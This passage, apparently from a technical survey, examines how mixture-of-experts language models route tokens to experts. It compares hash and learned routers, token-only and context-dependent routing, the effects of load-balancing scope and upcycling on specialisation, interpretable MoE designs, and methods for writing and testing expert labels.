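Two artificial cases mark the ends of the scale. If the routing log is shuffled, the token ID carries no information about the expert, and guesses are right about k/E of the time, or 12.5% in OLMoE. With hash routing, the token ID completely determines the expert.

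*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the learned router with a lookup table that assigns every token ID to one expert before training starts. The experts' token profiles are perfectly sharp but only reproduce the table, as in DeepSeek-V4's first layers.

The table below compares several ways of assigning tokens to experts. The model has one layer of 64 experts and was trained on Reddit discussions. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

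| How the layer assigns tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Table that balances the experts' traffic | 23.16 |
| Random table | 23.22 |
| Table that puts similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Table that spreads similar tokens out | 23.17 |
| Table based on position in the text | 25.07 |

The table that assigns similar tokens to the same expert would produce the most coherent profiles. An expert might receive only weekdays and months, for example. Yet the model using this table did worse than one using a random table, whose experts would have meaningless lists. A coherent list is therefore not evidence that the routing helps the model, and a share of 100% is not evidence that a router learned anything.

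Learned routing sometimes does slightly better than hashing. In a model with five layers of 16 experts, Roller and colleagues got a perplexity of 23.00 with a learned router and 23.21 with a hash. Their models were small by current standards.

A hash layer chooses the expert without using context, but the expert still receives the token's contextual hidden state, so it can process "Lord" differently in a hymn and in a parliamentary report.

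Roller and colleagues also tried routing tables keyed on the previous token, or on the next token as predicted by another model. With a previous-token table, an ordinary profile would show low shares for almost every token, even though a simple rule explains every choice. Low shares thus show that the explanation lies outside the current token, but the routing may still be orderly.

### The dispute over OpenMoE

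Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE's learned routers usually send a given token to the same experts, whatever the context. They call this context-independent specialisation and concluded that the routers behave much like a hash. Their main examples are "ed", which ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", and "an", which can be an article or the start of "another". Both tokens went overwhelmingly to a few of the 32 experts.

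The researchers also measured how unevenly each token ID with more than 128 occurrences was routed across the experts. Most token IDs were routed very unevenly, much more so than positions in the text. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, which they suspect is an upcycled model.

This evidence shows that a token's routing is concentrated in a few experts, but the routing could still depend on context. For example, if "ed" always went to one expert after a verb and to another after an adjective, its routing would be highly concentrated, but the choice between the two experts would depend entirely on context.

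OpenMoE's token lists suggest that the same token can go to different experts. The model sends each token to two experts, so if "ed" always went to the same pair, it could appear on at most two experts' lists. It is among the top tokens of experts 28, 30 and 31.

Wang and colleagues report the opposite result for gpt-oss-20b. In the experiment described earlier, "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday and coding contexts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Layer depth doesn't explain the disagreement, because OpenMoE's figures also come from a later layer, the third of its four mixture-of-experts layers and past the middle of the model.

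However, both results could be correct because they measure different things. A token might go to its usual experts 90% of the time, while comparing two deliberately contrasting contexts reveals the exceptions.

In another experiment, on more text, Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages and found that this lowered the highest probability the routers gave to any expert. The token IDs were unchanged, so that probability would not have fallen if the routers used only the IDs. This shows that context affects the routers' scores, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it changes which experts they pick.

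Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE's result comes from insufficient training. They offer no experiment to support this, and the existing evidence is mixed:

- Xue and colleagues compared versions of OpenMoE saved every 200 billion tokens. The preferences for "ed" and "an" were almost identical throughout, even though the developers changed the training task and cut the proportion of code partway through. If more training made routing more contextual, some change should have been visible over a trillion tokens.
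- That comparison covers only two token IDs, and it uses their average routing. Individual occurrences could have switched experts without changing the average.
- Muennighoff and colleagues did track individual occurrences in OLMoE. After 40% of pretraining, or about 2 trillion tokens, at most about 80% of the top-eight choices matched those of the final model. Routing was therefore still changing at a point when OpenMoE's training, at 1.1 trillion tokens, would have been over.

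OLMoE's changes may or may not have made its routing more contextual. Its developers released a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so anyone could check by calculating the token-only accuracy at each one. Until then, insufficient training is a plausible guess.

### Why similar hidden states get similar scores

The router's arithmetic explains why context should matter more in later layers. Because the router multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table P, the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their hidden states:

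P h₁ − P h₂ = P (h₁ − h₂)

A fixed matrix can stretch a vector by at most a certain factor, which is 1.89 for the toy router. The hidden states (2, 1) and (2, 1.1) are 0.1 apart, so their score vectors can be at most 0.189 apart. The actual distance is 0.173, and both tokens go to experts 2 and 1.

Proposition 1 in the paper by Wang and colleagues refines this limit. Hidden states from real text vary much more in some directions than in others, and the proposition concentrates on the main ones:

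distance between scores ≤ (largest stretch along the main directions) × (distance between hidden states along those directions) + remainder

The remainder covers the part of the difference outside the main directions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 1,200 main directions, this part was close to zero for most pairs of tokens. The actual distances between scores were far below the limit, so the proposition guarantees a maximum distance but doesn't estimate the actual distance well.

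Two occurrences of "apple" start as the same vector, and attention tends to make their hidden states differ more in later layers. As they diverge, the limit on the difference in their scores loosens, but the proposition doesn't establish how quickly this happens in a particular model.

A hidden state may also lack context useful for routing. Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (*Attention-Aware Routing*, 2026) gave OLMoE's router additional inputs that summarise recent attention weights, and trained only the routing parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 3.37 percentage points higher than with training the ordinary router alone. However, adding these inputs in every layer could make the model worse at recalling facts.

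### Is similarity necessary and sufficient?

Wang and colleagues state that similar hidden states are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. Taken literally, the claim of necessity is false. In all five models they tested, pairs of tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar router scores and sometimes had different ones. Proposition 1 allows this because it sets only an upper limit on the distance between scores.

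A hidden state in OLMoE has 2,048 numbers, and the router turns them into 64 scores, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any score. Even changes that do affect the scores may not change their ranking. In the toy layer, (2, 1) and (20, 1) are far apart, but both go to experts 2 and 1.

Sufficiency holds for scores but not always for the choice of experts. Ranking the scores and cutting the list after the top k turns a tiny difference into a different expert when two scores are almost tied. Two hidden states in the toy layer show the effect:

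| Hidden state | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 0.505 | 1.505 | −0.01 | 0.495 | 2 and 1 |
| (0.99, 1) | 0.495 | 1.495 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 2 and 4 |

The hidden states are only 0.02 apart, but they share one of their two experts. The expert that changes has a routing weight of 0.27, so the change could affect the layer's output considerably.

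Near-ties appear to be common in real models. Wang and colleagues removed the minor directions from the hidden states of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text and ran the router again. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but when they kept 1,200 of the 2,048 directions, the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes must be harmless, since an expert that falls from sixth to seventh place still runs in a model that uses eight.

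Lasy and colleagues define a routing margin that would identify these cases. An expert's margin is its score minus the kth-highest score among the other experts. It is positive when the router selects the expert and near zero when the decision is close. Expert 1 has a margin of 1 for the hidden state (2, 1) but only 0.01 for (1.01, 1). If the routing log recorded margins, a profile could separate clear choices from marginal ones.

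The claim of necessity and sufficiency is correct in one sense. The router's only input is the hidden state, so any effect of a token, topic or style on routing must pass through it.

### Predicting the router's choices

Lasy and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how much the token explains by predicting routing from several kinds of information. To predict from the token alone, they counted how often each token ID went to each expert in one set of text, then predicted that in new text it would go to the experts it had gone to most often. A second version used the current and previous tokens together.

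For comparison, they trained a classifier for each expert on sparse autoencoder features, using about a million tokens. They also trained classifiers on two simpler summaries of the hidden state. One kept the hidden state's largest entries, called neurons here, and the other kept the largest values after rotating the hidden state onto its main directions of variation. All three summaries used the same number of values per token, with 32 for OLMoE and 128 for gpt-oss-20b.

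The scores are macro-F1, the average of the experts' F1 scores. Both models send each token to an eighth of their experts, so random guessing would score about 0.125, and predicting that every expert is always active would score 0.22.

| Information used | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Token and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest neurons | 0.666 | 0.586 |
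| Main directions | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

A hash layer would score close to 1 from the token alone, far above either model. OLMoE's score of 0.564 corresponds roughly to guessing four or five of its eight active experts correctly, and gpt-oss-20b's 0.296 to guessing little more than one of its four. A top-token profile therefore captures much of the routing in this layer of OLMoE but misses most of it in this layer of gpt-oss-20b.

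The previous token helps only a little in both models. This probably understates its importance, because most token pairs are rare and a table of counts has little or no data for them. The classifiers can apply what they learn about a feature to token combinations they have never seen, so some of their advantage over the tables may come from this rather than from additional context.

The feature scores aren't an upper limit either, because the autoencoders use the hidden state from before the layer's attention step, while the router uses the one after it. The prediction therefore misses any context that this attention step adds.

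The results for gpt-oss-20b also depend heavily on the layer:

| Layer | Token | Token and previous token | Largest neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.519 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.638 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.586 | 0.730 |
| 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.559 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.630 | 0.789 |

The token-only score is lowest in layer 12, the layer in the main comparison. But it is below OLMoE's 0.564 in every layer tested, so the difference between the models doesn't come only from the choice of layer.

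In layer 4, two tokens predict the routing almost as well as the features do. By layer 12, the features score twice as high. This fits the view that early hidden states mostly reflect the token and later ones reflect context. That view doesn't explain why the token-only score then rises slightly towards layer 20 instead of continuing to fall.

The features do poorly in layer 16, but the neurons score 0.559 there, so the hidden state does contain the information, and the features' low score doesn't mean that routing in that layer depends on the token. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the prediction may be limited by the layer's autoencoder, which reconstructs the hidden state less accurately than those of the other four layers.

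When Lasy and colleagues kept only the most active feature for each token, they predicted routing less accurately than from the token ID alone in all five layers. With 32 features per token, their predictions were better than those from the token ID in all five. So when context determines the routing, describing it usually takes many features.

### The current token or the next one

Some of the apparent effect of context on routing comes from information about the next token. In OLMoE's later layers, routing follows the predicted token more closely than the input token. Muennighoff and colleagues found this by comparing the average top-1 shares for the two kinds of token in each layer. They attribute the pattern to the model being less certain of its prediction in the early layers.

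Layer 7 is in the middle of the model, and some of its experts respond to a subject on both sides. These are the shares for the religious expert, expert 7:

| Token | As the input token | As the predicted next token |
|---|---|---|
| Him | 100% | 94% |
| Jesus | 98% | 69% |
| Holy | 80% | 53% |
| Lord | 76% | 68% |
| glory | 75% | 72% |
| Spirit | 66% | 55% |
| Christ | 65% | 65% |

When the model predicts "Lord", the current token is often "the". An input-token profile counts that occurrence under "the", where it is hard to notice among thousands of others that were routed to other experts. The router appears to send "the" to this expert when a religious word is likely to follow. Some of the overlap has a simpler cause, though, since "Jesus" often comes before "Christ" and "Holy" before "Spirit".

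Expert 58's top input tokens are opening brackets, with shares up to 100%. Its top predicted tokens include "such" (100%), "see" (95%), "which" (91%) and "including" (88%). These words often come first inside brackets, so both lists reflect the same positions in the text. Someone who read only the predicted tokens might think the expert specializes in introducing examples.

A high share for a predicted token doesn't show that the router uses the prediction. The prediction and the routing both come from the hidden state, and in the last layers little computation remains between that state and the model's output, so we should expect a close association.

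### Prompts and generated text

Wang and colleagues found that routing on a prompt doesn't predict routing on the answer. They gave pairs of related requests to Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model trained to follow instructions. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and a third asked the model to solve mathematics problems in different languages.

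Expert use was almost identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. Once it began to answer, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and the prompts' routing didn't indicate which would happen. The comparison didn't hold the tokens fixed, so vocabulary alone could explain part of the drop. Paired requests probably share much of their wording, while answers in two languages share very little.

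In each of the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues kept the 12 experts that the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph and removed the other 20. Doing this in the last two layers raised the model's prediction error by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but by much more when the text included answers. Someone who had profiled only prompts might have concluded that those 20 experts did almost nothing.

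The router works the same way whether the model is reading text or generating it. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so running a saved conversation through the model again should reproduce the original routing, apart from rounding differences. Generated answers differ from other input in their text and in their position after a prompt. A profile of a chat model in use should therefore include complete conversations in the model's chat format, with separate counts for prompts and answers.

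## Why profiles differ between models and training methods

Two profiles may differ because of how the models were built and trained, as well as because of the text or the ranking formula. The number of experts, how the experts are initialized and how training balances the load between them can all affect which tokens are routed to the same expert. The length of training often matters less than expected, because routing settles early.

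### How early the routing settles

Muennighoff and colleagues define router saturation as the fraction of a checkpoint's expert choices that match those of the finished model:

router saturation = average over tokens of (number of experts chosen by both the checkpoint and the finished model) / k

If a checkpoint of the toy layer sent a token to experts 1 and 2, and the finished layer sent it to experts 2 and 4, saturation for that token would be 50%. In OLMoE, random routing would give an average saturation of 12.5% when all eight chosen experts are compared, and 1.6% when only the top expert is compared.

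On web text, saturation in the most settled layers reached about 60% after 20 billion of OLMoE's 5 trillion training tokens, and about 80% after 40% of training. Later layers settled sooner, while layer 0 lagged far behind the others. Two checkpoints may therefore give quite different profiles for layer 0 but similar ones for layer 12. Even at 100% saturation, the routing weights can change, which would alter a profile that sums weights but not one that counts choices.

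A profile can also be more stable than the saturation figures imply, because individual occurrences of a token can switch experts without changing the average. This may help explain why OpenMoE's preferences for "ed" and "an" barely changed between checkpoints, despite changes to its training data and task. Xue and colleagues suggest that once an expert has learned to process a token, sending the token to an unfamiliar expert raises the loss, so training returns it to the original one. They infer that the router learned its preferences at about the warm-up stage. But their first checkpoint came after 200 billion tokens, so OLMoE is better evidence that preferences settle very early.

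Fine-tuning also seems to change routing little. Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE to follow instructions without the load-balancing penalty, and the distribution of tokens over experts stayed about the same. They compared each expert's share of tokens, not which token IDs it received. Still, if a base model and its chat version have different profiles, the first thing to rule out is a difference in the text used to compute them.

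### Models whose experts start as copies

Developers can build a mixture-of-experts model by upcycling a trained dense model. They copy each feed-forward network into all the experts of its layer, add a new router and continue training. The experts are identical at first, so if the routing weights add up to one, the router's choice of experts doesn't affect the layer's output until training makes the experts differ.

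Upcycling is the usual explanation for Mixtral's weak specialisation by domain. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that upcycled experts have limited room to specialise because they all start as copies of the same dense model's weights. Xue and colleagues also use upcycling to explain why Mixtral lacks the strong token-ID preferences they found in OpenMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. In their view, the dense model had already learned higher-level meaning before the router began to train, so the router relied less on token IDs.

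This is a hypothesis, and even its premise, that Mixtral was developed from the dense model Mistral 7B, is uncertain. Both papers rely on outside reports for this premise. Xue and colleagues cite a social media post and call the premise probable.

The closest experiment measured performance rather than specialisation. Muennighoff and colleagues upcycled a 1-billion-parameter dense model, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a model with eight experts per layer, two of them active. They trained it on another 610 billion tokens and compared it with an otherwise equivalent model trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead at about 600 billion. Adding noise to the copied weights, which might have helped the experts become more different from one another, didn't improve performance. These results fit the idea that copied experts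 are less flexible. However, Muennighoff and colleagues note that the dense model had been trained for unusually long, which may have left its parameters so well suited to a dense model that the copies had little room to change. Upcycling a less heavily trained model might give different results.

Mixtral also differs from OLMoE in having 8 experts per layer instead of 64, each of which processes a larger fraction of the tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also suggest that load balancing may be why earlier studies, including the one on Mixtral, found little specialisation. Mixtral's routing is still partly specialised, since the two busiest experts for a word class handle half of that class on average, twice what they would handle if tokens were spread evenly. A direct test would be to train an upcycled model and one from scratch on the same data, with the same router and load balancing,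 and compare their profiles.

### How load balancing can split up a subject

The usual balancing penalty combines each expert's fraction of the tokens with its average router probability, so it depends on which tokens the program counts together.

Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. The router splits code tokens evenly between experts 1 and 2 and prose tokens evenly between experts 3 and 4, and it always gives the chosen expert a probability of 1. One batch contains only code, and another contains only prose.

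| Tokens counted | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code batch | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Prose batch | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Both together | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

The routing is perfectly even over the two batches combined, so the penalty is 1. If the program instead computes a penalty for each batch and averages them, the result is 2 for the same routing.

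The penalty for the code batch is 4 × (½ × P₁ + ½ × P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities of experts 1 and 2. Training treats the fractions as fixed and can lower the penalty only by changing the probabilities, so it moves probability on code tokens from experts 1 and 2 to experts 3 and 4. The prose batch creates the opposite pressure, and both subjects end up spread over all four experts. When the program counts the batches together, the penalty is 4 × ¼ × (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄). The probabilities add up to 1, so this penalty is always 1 and creates no pressure to break up the code experts.

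Balancing within each batch still allows experts to specialize in different kinds of tokens within a subject. One expert could handle brackets and another variable names, as long as each batch contains enough of both. A model trained this way might therefore have experts with clear profiles for punctuation and word classes but none for code or law.

In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this partly explains why most studies have found patterns at the level of tokens rather than domains. Large training runs split each batch over many devices. Common software computes the penalty separately on each device, which may hold only a few sequences, often from one domain. Qiu and colleagues instead combined the expert counts from all devices before computing the penalty. When they had too few devices to process the whole batch at once, they added up the counts over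 successive steps.

They trained models of three sizes. These are some of the results:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 21.3% |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 7.198 | 25.4% |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 48.1% |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 54.3% |
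| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 42.1% |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 128 | 5.779 | 46.3% |

Experts also specialised more when balancing covered the whole batch. With small-batch balancing, experts had similar usage across code, mathematics and English literature, and none received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With whole-batch balancing, many received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Chinese legal, literary and instruction texts shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were also among the busiest for code.

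Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on these frequencies and didn't do more rigorous validation. Their results show that wider balancing allows domains to use different experts. Because they didn't hold the tokens fixed, the results don't show that those experts respond to topic independently of vocabulary.

To separate the effect of the tokens' diversity from that of their number, Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty on random tokens from the whole batch, but only as many as a single device would hold. Perplexity was 7.214, close to the 7.198 from balancing over the whole batch and well below the 7.383 from balancing over two sequences on one device. So the improvement came mostly from mixing different texts. In a shorter run, cutting the weight of the small-batch penalty to a half or an eighth lowered perplexity by less than 0.02, while balancing over the whole batch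 lowered it by 0.13.

Models that switched from balancing over two sequences to balancing over 512 did better the earlier they switched, with perplexities of 7.283, 7.297 and 7.322 for switches after 10%, 30% and 50% of training. Even the earliest switch recovered only about half of the gain from balancing over 512 sequences throughout, as expected if routing settles early. Two models that ended training with identical balancing may therefore have different profiles.

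Balancing over the whole batch slowed training of the largest model by 5.8%, mostly because individual devices had less even workloads. Adding a very weak local penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, with little loss of performance.

### Scope, method and dropped tokens

*MoE Routing Testbed*, a paper from Amazon, compared 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope (the number of sequences balanced together). Its small models had one layer of 32 experts, with four active per token, and were trained on Wikipedia in eight languages. Specialisation was measured by routing purity, which is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over all experts. An expert that received all eight languages equally would score 12.5%, and one that received only Thai would score 100%. The measure excluded tokens that don't identify a language, such as digits.

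Models balanced over a single sequence gained purity only by using their experts less evenly. Wider scopes allowed both higher purity and more even use. At the same scope, the choice among four balancing methods, including the usual penalty and DeepSeek's bias, made little difference. Qiu and colleagues had also found that the bias method performed much worse with small batches, so using it instead of the penalty doesn't necessarily avoid the problems of a narrow scope.

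Scope helped much less when experts had limited capacity. Some training programs cap the number of tokens an expert can process per batch and drop the rest, which pass through the layer without an expert. In the Amazon experiments, stricter caps lowered the highest purity that any model reached. OpenMoE dropped tokens this way, while OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE did not.

Most of the eight languages have their own script, so a router could reach high purity from token IDs alone. The experiments are therefore good evidence that balancing can prevent experts from dividing text by language, but weaker evidence that it does the same for topics that share a vocabulary. The researchers also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary data. Balancing over the widest scope gave the lowest loss, with the largest gains on scientific and mathematical text. This is consistent with better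 specialisation, although they measured purity only in the small models.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that the balancing penalty often makes experts overlap and routing too uniform, in this case during post-training. They add training objectives to counteract this.

### A mathematical account of the same effect

Proposition 2 in the paper by Wang and colleagues offers a possible reason why small batches weaken specialisation. It splits each hidden state into a part μ that all the tokens share and a part ξ that differs between them:

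h = μ + ξ

The router's scores are then Pμ + Pξ. In the toy layer, a shared part of (2, 0) would add 1, 1, −2 and −1 to the four experts' scores, which would favour experts 1 and 2 for every token. By the proposition, a router with nearly perfect balance must make all these additions nearly equal. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the ranking nor the softmax, so the shared part then has almost no effect on the routing.

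The proof assumes that the scores are small, which makes the softmax nearly linear:

probability of expert e ≈ (1/E) × (1 + its score − the average score)

The individual parts ξ are independent and average to zero over many tokens, so only μ contributes to the average. The average probability of each expert can then equal 1/E only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score.

In a batch that contains only code, μ includes whatever marks all the tokens as code, so a router that ignores μ loses the information it would need to send code to particular experts. Wang and colleagues add that μ changes from one small batch to the next, which makes it harder for the router to find informative directions.

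Wang and colleagues' model simplifies training considerably by replacing the usual penalty with the squared distance between the average probabilities and an even spread, and by leaving out the language-modelling loss, which rewards useful differences between experts. They expect only part of the effect in practice, and they didn't train models to test the explanation.

A related pattern does appear in gpt-oss-20b. Tokens' hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's scores don't become correspondingly more alike after layer 11, because the router suppresses the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini, which uses a balancing method without the penalty, shows no such suppression. However, its developers also used a different optimiser, and its hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress. The comparison therefore can't isolate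 the effect of the penalty.

### More and smaller experts

Muennighoff and colleagues varied the number of experts while keeping the total and active parameters the same:

| Experts per layer | Active per token | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| 64 | 8 | about 4.4 billion |

Increasing the number of experts from 8 to 32 improved two benchmark scores by around 10%, and increasing it to 64 added another 1% to 2%. The experts' profiles were not compared.

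In all three versions, an evenly used expert receives an eighth of the tokens, so smaller experts don't automatically have narrower profiles. But the router can distinguish tokens more finely when more experts are active. With one active expert, "Lord" in a hymn and "Lord" in a parliamentary report go either to the same expert or to different ones. With eight, they can share six experts and differ in two. Each expert's profile then describes a smaller part of what happens to a token. Reducing k/E, by contrast, makes routing sparser, which Herbst and colleagues associate with neurons that respond to fewer concepts.

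### Designs for readable experts

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so the model builds each expert from two parts, one from each of two sets of 512. This gives 512 × 512 possible pairs while storing only 1,024 parts.

Some of the resulting profiles are very specific. One expert's top tokens come from the names of US states, and another's from chemical formulas. Two experts respond to the token "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", which suggests that they use context. But seven of the "Bay Area" expert's top ten entries are "Water", from names such as the San Diego County Water Authority, so the published label "Bay Areas" is too narrow. The percentages beside these tokens are routing scores for single occurrences, so they aren't comparable with OLMoE's shares.

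Park and colleagues also removed Monet experts whose routing score for one subject was at least twice that for any other. Removing the biology experts lowered accuracy in biology by 4.7 percentage points, and accuracy in most other subjects changed less. No expert in OLMoE met this criterion, so they removed its most active expert for each subject, and the losses in accuracy were spread more widely across subjects. That comparison favours Monet, because one OLMoE expert accounts for a much larger share of its layer's computation.

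Monet scored slightly lower than ordinary dense models of similar total size. Park and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 100 billion tokens each. The better version of Monet averaged 45.3%, 47.8% and 51.1% on eight benchmarks at three sizes, while the dense models averaged 46.3%, 48.4% and 52.0%.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, a model that aims to make the neurons inside its experts interpretable. It keeps most neurons in each expert inactive, and its router favours the experts with the fewest active neurons. Yang and colleagues tested it on chess and language, and report performance comparable to dense models, better perplexity than GPT-2 (2019), and higher interpretability scores than sparse autoencoders. Since the router partly selects for sparse activity, two tokens could share an expert because they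 each activate few of its neurons, rather than because of their meaning.

In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) started from trained dense models. Their Mixture of Decoders replaces a feed-forward layer with a sparse layer that learns to reproduce the original layer's output. Each expert is a differently scaled version of one shared matrix, so a layer can hold up to 86,015 experts. They trained 108 sparse layers for four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, Mixture of Decoders layers preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders, which are wide replacement layers with few active neurons. The two kinds of layer did similarly well on 34 tests of whether units detect or steer particular concepts.

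The replacement still only approximates the original layer. For GPT-2, it has 37.7 million parameters, about eight times as many as that layer. A profile of one of its experts describes one way to divide up the dense layer's work, not a division that the original model learned.

Ternovtsii and Bilak changed only how the router scores the experts. Each expert has a learned reference vector, or semantic anchor, and its score depends on the angle between that vector and the hidden state:

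score = temperature × cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the anchor

The temperature is a learned number that controls how sharply the scores differ. Anyone can inspect which anchors a token is closest to, and can do something similar with the rows of P in an ordinary router. The main difference from an ordinary router is that vector length does not affect the score.

Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialisation depended mainly on the training recipe, including the number of active experts at the start and a penalty for experts that received too few or too many tokens. They compared cosine routing with ordinary routing, using 256 experts per layer and three training runs of each kind. When training began with one active expert and later used four, perplexity was 12.57 for cosine routing and 12.45 for ordinary routing. When it began with two, perplexity was 12.52 for cosine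 routing and 12.57 for ordinary routing. The two methods also had similar scores for how well each expert's tokens belonged together. Ternovtsii and Bilak classified 44% to 54% of the specialisation as syntactic, so the name "semantic anchor" fits only part of it.

### Comparing two models fairly

A comparison should use the same passages, counting rule, ranking and minimum number of occurrences for both models. If the models have different tokenizers, "penicillin" may be one token in one and three in the other. Comparing only words that are a single token in both models avoids this problem, but the results should include how much of the text those words cover.

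The models should also have a similar k/E, because it limits how strong a preference can look. If experts are used evenly and all k choices are counted, the highest possible lift is E/k, which is 4 for Mixtral, 8 for OLMoE and 16 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A token with a 50% share has a lift of 2, 4 or 8 in these models, respectively. Separate shuffled baselines help when k/E differs, but they can't make the experts equally selective. An expert that receives a quarter of all tokens will usually have a broader profile than one that receives a sixteenth.

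Comparisons between models should match layers by relative depth. OLMoE's layer 7, counting from 0, is the eighth of 16, so its counterpart in a 48-layer model is the 24th. Using the larger model's eighth layer instead would compare a middle layer with an early one.

Expert numbers identify experts only within a single training run. Expert 3 at two checkpoints of OLMoE is the same expert at different times, but it has no special relation to expert 3 in another model or in a second run with different random starting values. One way to find counterparts is to run both models on the same text and measure the overlap of each pair of experts, which is the number of token positions that both process divided by the number that at least one processes. The one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap can then be compared with the best pairing after shuffling. Some experts may have no counterpart,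 since one model can use two experts for tokens that the other sends to one.

To find out why profiles differ, researchers need models that differ in only one respect, with several training runs of each. Mixtral and OLMoE differ in training data, number of experts and probably initialisation, so comparing their profiles can't show which of these made OLMoE's experts more specialised.

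## Writing a label for an expert and testing it

A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" implies both that the router sends tokens inside LaTeX formulas to the expert and that the expert then makes a closing bracket more likely to come next. A top-token profile provides evidence only about the first claim.

Two recent methods use language models to write and test labels. In both, an explainer model reads examples of text that the expert processed and writes the label. A scorer model then uses the label to judge examples that the explainer didn't see.

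### Labels from an expert's strongest passages

Herbst and colleagues started from their two million tokens of short excerpts and labelled each expert in four steps:

1. They scored each excerpt by its highest value of routing weight times output norm for that expert, and kept the expert's top 40 excerpts.
2. They gave the explainer 20 of these at random, with the expert's tokens marked. For up to five of the strongest tokens in each excerpt, they added the three next tokens that the expert promoted most. To find those, they multiplied the expert's output vector by the table that the model uses to score next tokens, a method known as the logit lens.
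3. The explainer wrote one sentence of 3 to 12 words.
4. The scorer received the label, 10 of the expert's other top excerpts and 10 top excerpts from other experts in the layer. For each one, it judged whether the marked tokens fitted the label.

Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the labels and tested them. For expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, it wrote "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", then classified all 20 excerpts correctly, for an F1 of 1.0. Herbst and colleagues ran the procedure on eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3 often scored above 0.9.

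The perfect score for expert 17 supports the part of its label about LaTeX formulas, but not the part about closing. The scorer saw marked text but not the promoted tokens, so it could not check whether the expert closes anything. The label "LaTeX formulas" alone might have scored just as well.

The test also covers only an expert's 40 strongest excerpts, so a label can fit those and be wrong about most of the rest. The 40 are 0.06% of the 62,500 excerpts in the sample, while an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the sample's two million tokens.

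### Labels from sparse autoencoder features

RouterInterp, the method of Lasy and colleagues, tries to cover more of what an expert receives. It first looks for the sparse autoencoder features that push the router towards the expert by raising its routing margin. A feature's contribution to the margin is approximately

contribution = feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient of the margin)

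where the gradient shows how the margin changes as the hidden state changes.

In the toy layer, expert 1 has a margin of 1 over expert 4 for the hidden state (2, 1). The margin's gradient is the difference between their rows of P, which is (0.5, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1, −1). Suppose a feature with direction (1, 0) has an activation of 2. It contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the margin, so removing it should lower the margin from 1 to −1. Without the feature, the hidden state is (0, 1), expert 1 scores 0 and its rivals all score 1, so the margin is −1, as estimated, and the router no longer selects expert 1. In a real model, the estimate is less exact because removing a feature can change which rival the margin is measured against.

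For each feature, Lasy and colleagues took its average positive contribution on tokens routed to the expert and subtracted its average on tokens that weren't. They assigned each feature to at most one expert and kept each expert's top 45 features.

They then collected passages in which each feature was active, and separated those where the router chose the expert from those where it didn't. If a feature is active on opening brackets, for example, comparing the two groups might show that the expert receives only brackets that follow a function name in Python. Claude Sonnet 5 read the groups and wrote one description, merging features that showed the same pattern.

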